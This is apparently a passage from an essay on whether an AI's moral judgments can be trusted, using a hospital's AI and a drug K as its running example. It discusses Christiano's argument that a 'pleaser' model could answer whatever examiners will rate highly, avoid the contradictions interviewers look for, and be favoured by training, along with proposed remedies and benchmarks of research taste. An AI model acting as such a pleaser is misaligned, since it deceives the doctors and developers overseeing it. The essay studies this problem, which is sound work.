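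She also describes a way to build a moral track record. Suppose you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and more often than not you later came to agree with the friend after reflection or new experience. It may be reasonable to think that the friend is more likely to be right about the questions on which you still disagree. As in Goldman's eclipse example, you can check the other person's record yourself, but you check it against your own later judgment instead of the sky.

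Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that the suffering of animals matters, and John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth for the equality of women. Both were utilitarians, and Pierson asks whether such successes are evidence that today's utilitarians are also ahead of their time, for instance in giving great weight to people who don't exist yet. McGrath accepts that these successes count in favour of utilitarianism, but says we would have to compare the records of other schools. We would also need to count each school's moral claims that never caught on.

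The hospital could keep a complete record of its AI's verdicts. It would ask the AI about a hundred moral questions that divide the staff, seal the verdicts so that they can't sway the staff, and check several years later which way opinion had moved. Even then, the AI might succeed just by forecasting opinion, as it might with the volunteers who remember both kinds of sedation. All hundred would also be questions that people can eventually think through for themselves, which may not be true of K.

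People can sometimes recognise a bad judge more easily than a good one. Sherman reports that McGrath, pressed by the philosopher Nathan King, agreed that the abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', because money from the slave trade was likely to distort the opponents' views. Nobody had an independent check that money distorts moral opinions, but it plainly distorts other kinds of opinion. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

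The doctors can ask the same thing about the AI. If its developer sells the equipment that produces L, the doctors should discount its warning about K. If the developer trained it to give answers that people approve of, its incentive is harder to detect, because that incentive doesn't favour any particular conclusion.

### Three models with the same record

In 2020, Paul Christiano, who worked on the debate experiments with Barnes, developed this last worry into an argument about what he calls inaccessible information. He counts information as accessible if people can check it, directly or with the help of other accessible information. He also counts it as accessible if the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly would also give this information correctly. For example, a model trained to forecast the next minute, hour and day might also forecast the next month, though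 Christiano is unsure how far such transfer can be trusted. The answer has to be correct, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made that weight accessible.

What Alice will say next is accessible, because we can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be, even if a model has to work it out to predict her words. Similarly, people can find out whether an argument is convincing more easily than whether it is correct. At the hospital, the patients' later reports are accessible, but whether K is wrong is not.

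Christiano compares three models that could lie behind the same correct predictions:

- The predictor answers only questions that people can check.
- The reporter uses everything the predictor has worked out, and also states it honestly when someone asks about things nobody can check.
- The pleaser replaces every question with another one, namely which answer the examiner will rate most highly.

(The names are not his. He calls the third the "instrumental policy".) Their answers about K would compare as follows:

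| Question | Predictor | Reporter | Pleaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this patient have nightmares? | Its best forecast | The same forecast | The same forecast, because the nurses will find out |
| Is K wrong? Later: ought the hospital to avoid K? | No coherent answers | Matching answers, because both express one view | Matching answers, because the interviewer will compare them |
| Why is K wrong? | No coherent answer | What it has concluded | The explanation that doctors will find most credible |

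A prediction test can't separate the pleaser from the reporter, because the most accurate answer to a checkable question also earns the best rating. Questioning for contradictions does expose the predictor, which has no coherent story to tell, and would also expose a weak pleaser that misjudged what the interviewer would notice. But a capable pleaser can work out which contradictions the interviewer will look for and avoid them, using the same ability that makes an AI worth consulting about K. Adding further checks only gives it more information about what the interviewer wants.

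Training may even favour the pleaser. The reporter needs some extra machinery to translate what it has worked out into honest words, while the pleaser needs only the substitution of one question for another, plus knowledge of people that it already has. The checks themselves can also be biased against honesty, since the truth sometimes looks wrong to us. Suppose that on one uncheckable question in a hundred, the honest answer strikes the examiner as a mistake. A reporter then gets through a hundred such questions without an objection with probability

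$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

while a perfect pleaser always does. If the doctors began by thinking the two equally likely, a flawless performance should lower their probability for the reporter from 0.50 to about 0.27.

Alex Flint illustrates the argument in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* with a world that has machine learning but has not discovered Newton's laws. People there train a model on several hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets accurately. They then want it to explain why the planets move that way. Nobody knows the true laws, so they can't check its explanation against them. Instead they reward explanations that are short and plausible, which trains the model to produce whatever people find plausible. A commenter on Flint's reply doubts that the model would have discovered Newton's laws at all, since ancient astronomers predicted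 movements in the sky without them. Farr's elevation law is another example of accurate prediction without the true explanation.

The doubt is stronger for K. Christiano expects models to acquire hidden knowledge because it helps them predict things that people can check. A model may need information about what a patient felt to forecast nightmares, but it can forecast hormone levels without representing whether K is wrong. So even an honest reporter might have no moral knowledge to report.

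### Christiano's remedies and Flint's reply

Christiano suggests several ways to favour the reporter but is not very confident in any of them. One relies on the difference between giving an answer because it is true and giving it because it earns a reward. If weaker models are straightforward, there might be an abrupt change when a stronger model begins to say what the examiner will reward, and each version could help people check the next. Using one version to check the next is a stricter form of Goldman's idea that a proven expert can vouch for others. Even a crude understanding of what goes on inside the model would help to detect the change, but Christiano knew of no concrete way to get that understanding and build it into training.

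Developers could also favor models that use less computation. A pleaser has to find out what is true and then decide what to say, so simply reporting the truth should take slightly less. But developers who always chose the model that used the least computation would end up with less capable models. Christiano also considers asking two models that can't communicate to give the same account, in the hope that the truth is the easiest one for both to settle on. He thinks this scheme is unlikely to work. Copies of one AI could also coordinate on what the doctors want to hear.

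Developers might instead keep a model ignorant of how they train and test it, so that it can't tailor its answers to the test. Christiano doubts this would work, because a capable model may work out the missing facts. He is also sceptical that models will never hold much important inaccessible knowledge. He calls his argument informal and thinks one of its gaps may lead to a solution.

Flint goes further and thinks that if people can't tell an honest program from a pleasing one by its answers, they have to look inside it and should rely more on design, as engineers do with aeroplanes and microwaves. Developers usually build AI by searching a large space of possible programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure. Chopstick factories don't work this way, with one part turning out sticks of every shape and another only sending back scores.

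Christiano replied that design was performing far worse than search in AI, though AI systems might one day do the designing themselves. Another commenter raised a problem that applies to K. If people want an AI to learn concepts that they don't have and didn't put in by hand, they won't understand some of what it learns, even if they designed the learning method and understand every part of that method. Flint agreed that a well-designed AI would probably still search for its own explanations, and defended design only for the basic architecture. So design might give the doctors a reason to believe that the AI reports its conclusions honestly, but it would not let them see that the conclusions are correct by reading them.

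### From proving theorems to judging proposals

Whether skill at checkable tasks comes with good judgment is partly an empirical question. AI is now extremely good at tasks whose results people or programs can check. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day.

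Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable labels, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the comparisons in which the researchers reported strong confidence. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label on 77% of these 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, a score that random guessing would reach about one time in 25.

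A rerun with newer models gives no sign that judgment improved along with mathematics. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below half doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse than guessing.

Theorems and safety proposals differ in many ways, and the models that proved the theorems were not the ones in these tests. Safety research offers a closer comparison. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AI can therefore outperform experts in this field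 when it can measure its progress, yet agree with them only weakly about which proposals are good.

*TastyBench* instead asked models to predict from summaries which papers would gain citations faster. Frontier models were quite bad at this. The paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

The low agreement between models and experts in *TASTE* could mean that the models lack judgment, or that the experts' preferences are a poor guide to which research would succeed. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either the models or the people had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models might also hold better views than they express, as Christiano's argument allows. Low agreement is at least some evidence that these models are not yet good pleasers in this field, because a good pleaser would know which proposal the experts liked. Developers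 could raise a model's score by training it on many such preferences, but the higher score might show only that the model had learned the experts' tastes.

Other tests share this limit. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores, so its answer key is also human opinion. Someone could at least carry out a research proposal and see the result. For a doctor deciding whether good predictions should raise $g$, these studies show that an AI can have impressive skill in one area and mediocre judgment in another. They don't measure how often an AI that predicts well also judges well about right and wrong.

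### How people rate AI moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without revealing which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every dimension, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy they seemed. When the researchers then asked them to pick out the AI, they did better than chance, perhaps because its answers seemed too good.

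Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used a harder comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Both studies used models that are now old, so current models may well give better advice.

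Such ratings have some value, because a high rating rules out some gross mistakes on questions that people understand. Cholbi observes that basic moral knowledge is widespread, since nearly everyone knows that there are reasons not to lie, injure people or break promises. Most readers would have noticed if an AI had recommended cruelty in ordinary cases.

But participants who call advice "correct" are giving their own opinion, and the researchers had no separate list of correct answers. A participant may prefer an answer because it is clearer, more polite or closer to what they already believed. Ratings also do not measure whether the advice would be right about unfamiliar cases, whether the AI would act on it, or whether it expresses what the AI has concluded. The pleaser, which chooses its answers to win approval, should do at least as well as the reporter on such a survey.

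A survey about K would be even weaker. Readers who approve of advice to a friend about a broken promise can compare it with their own experience of promises. If the hospital asked a thousand people to rate the AI's explanation of why K is wrong, they could compare it only with how explanations usually sound.
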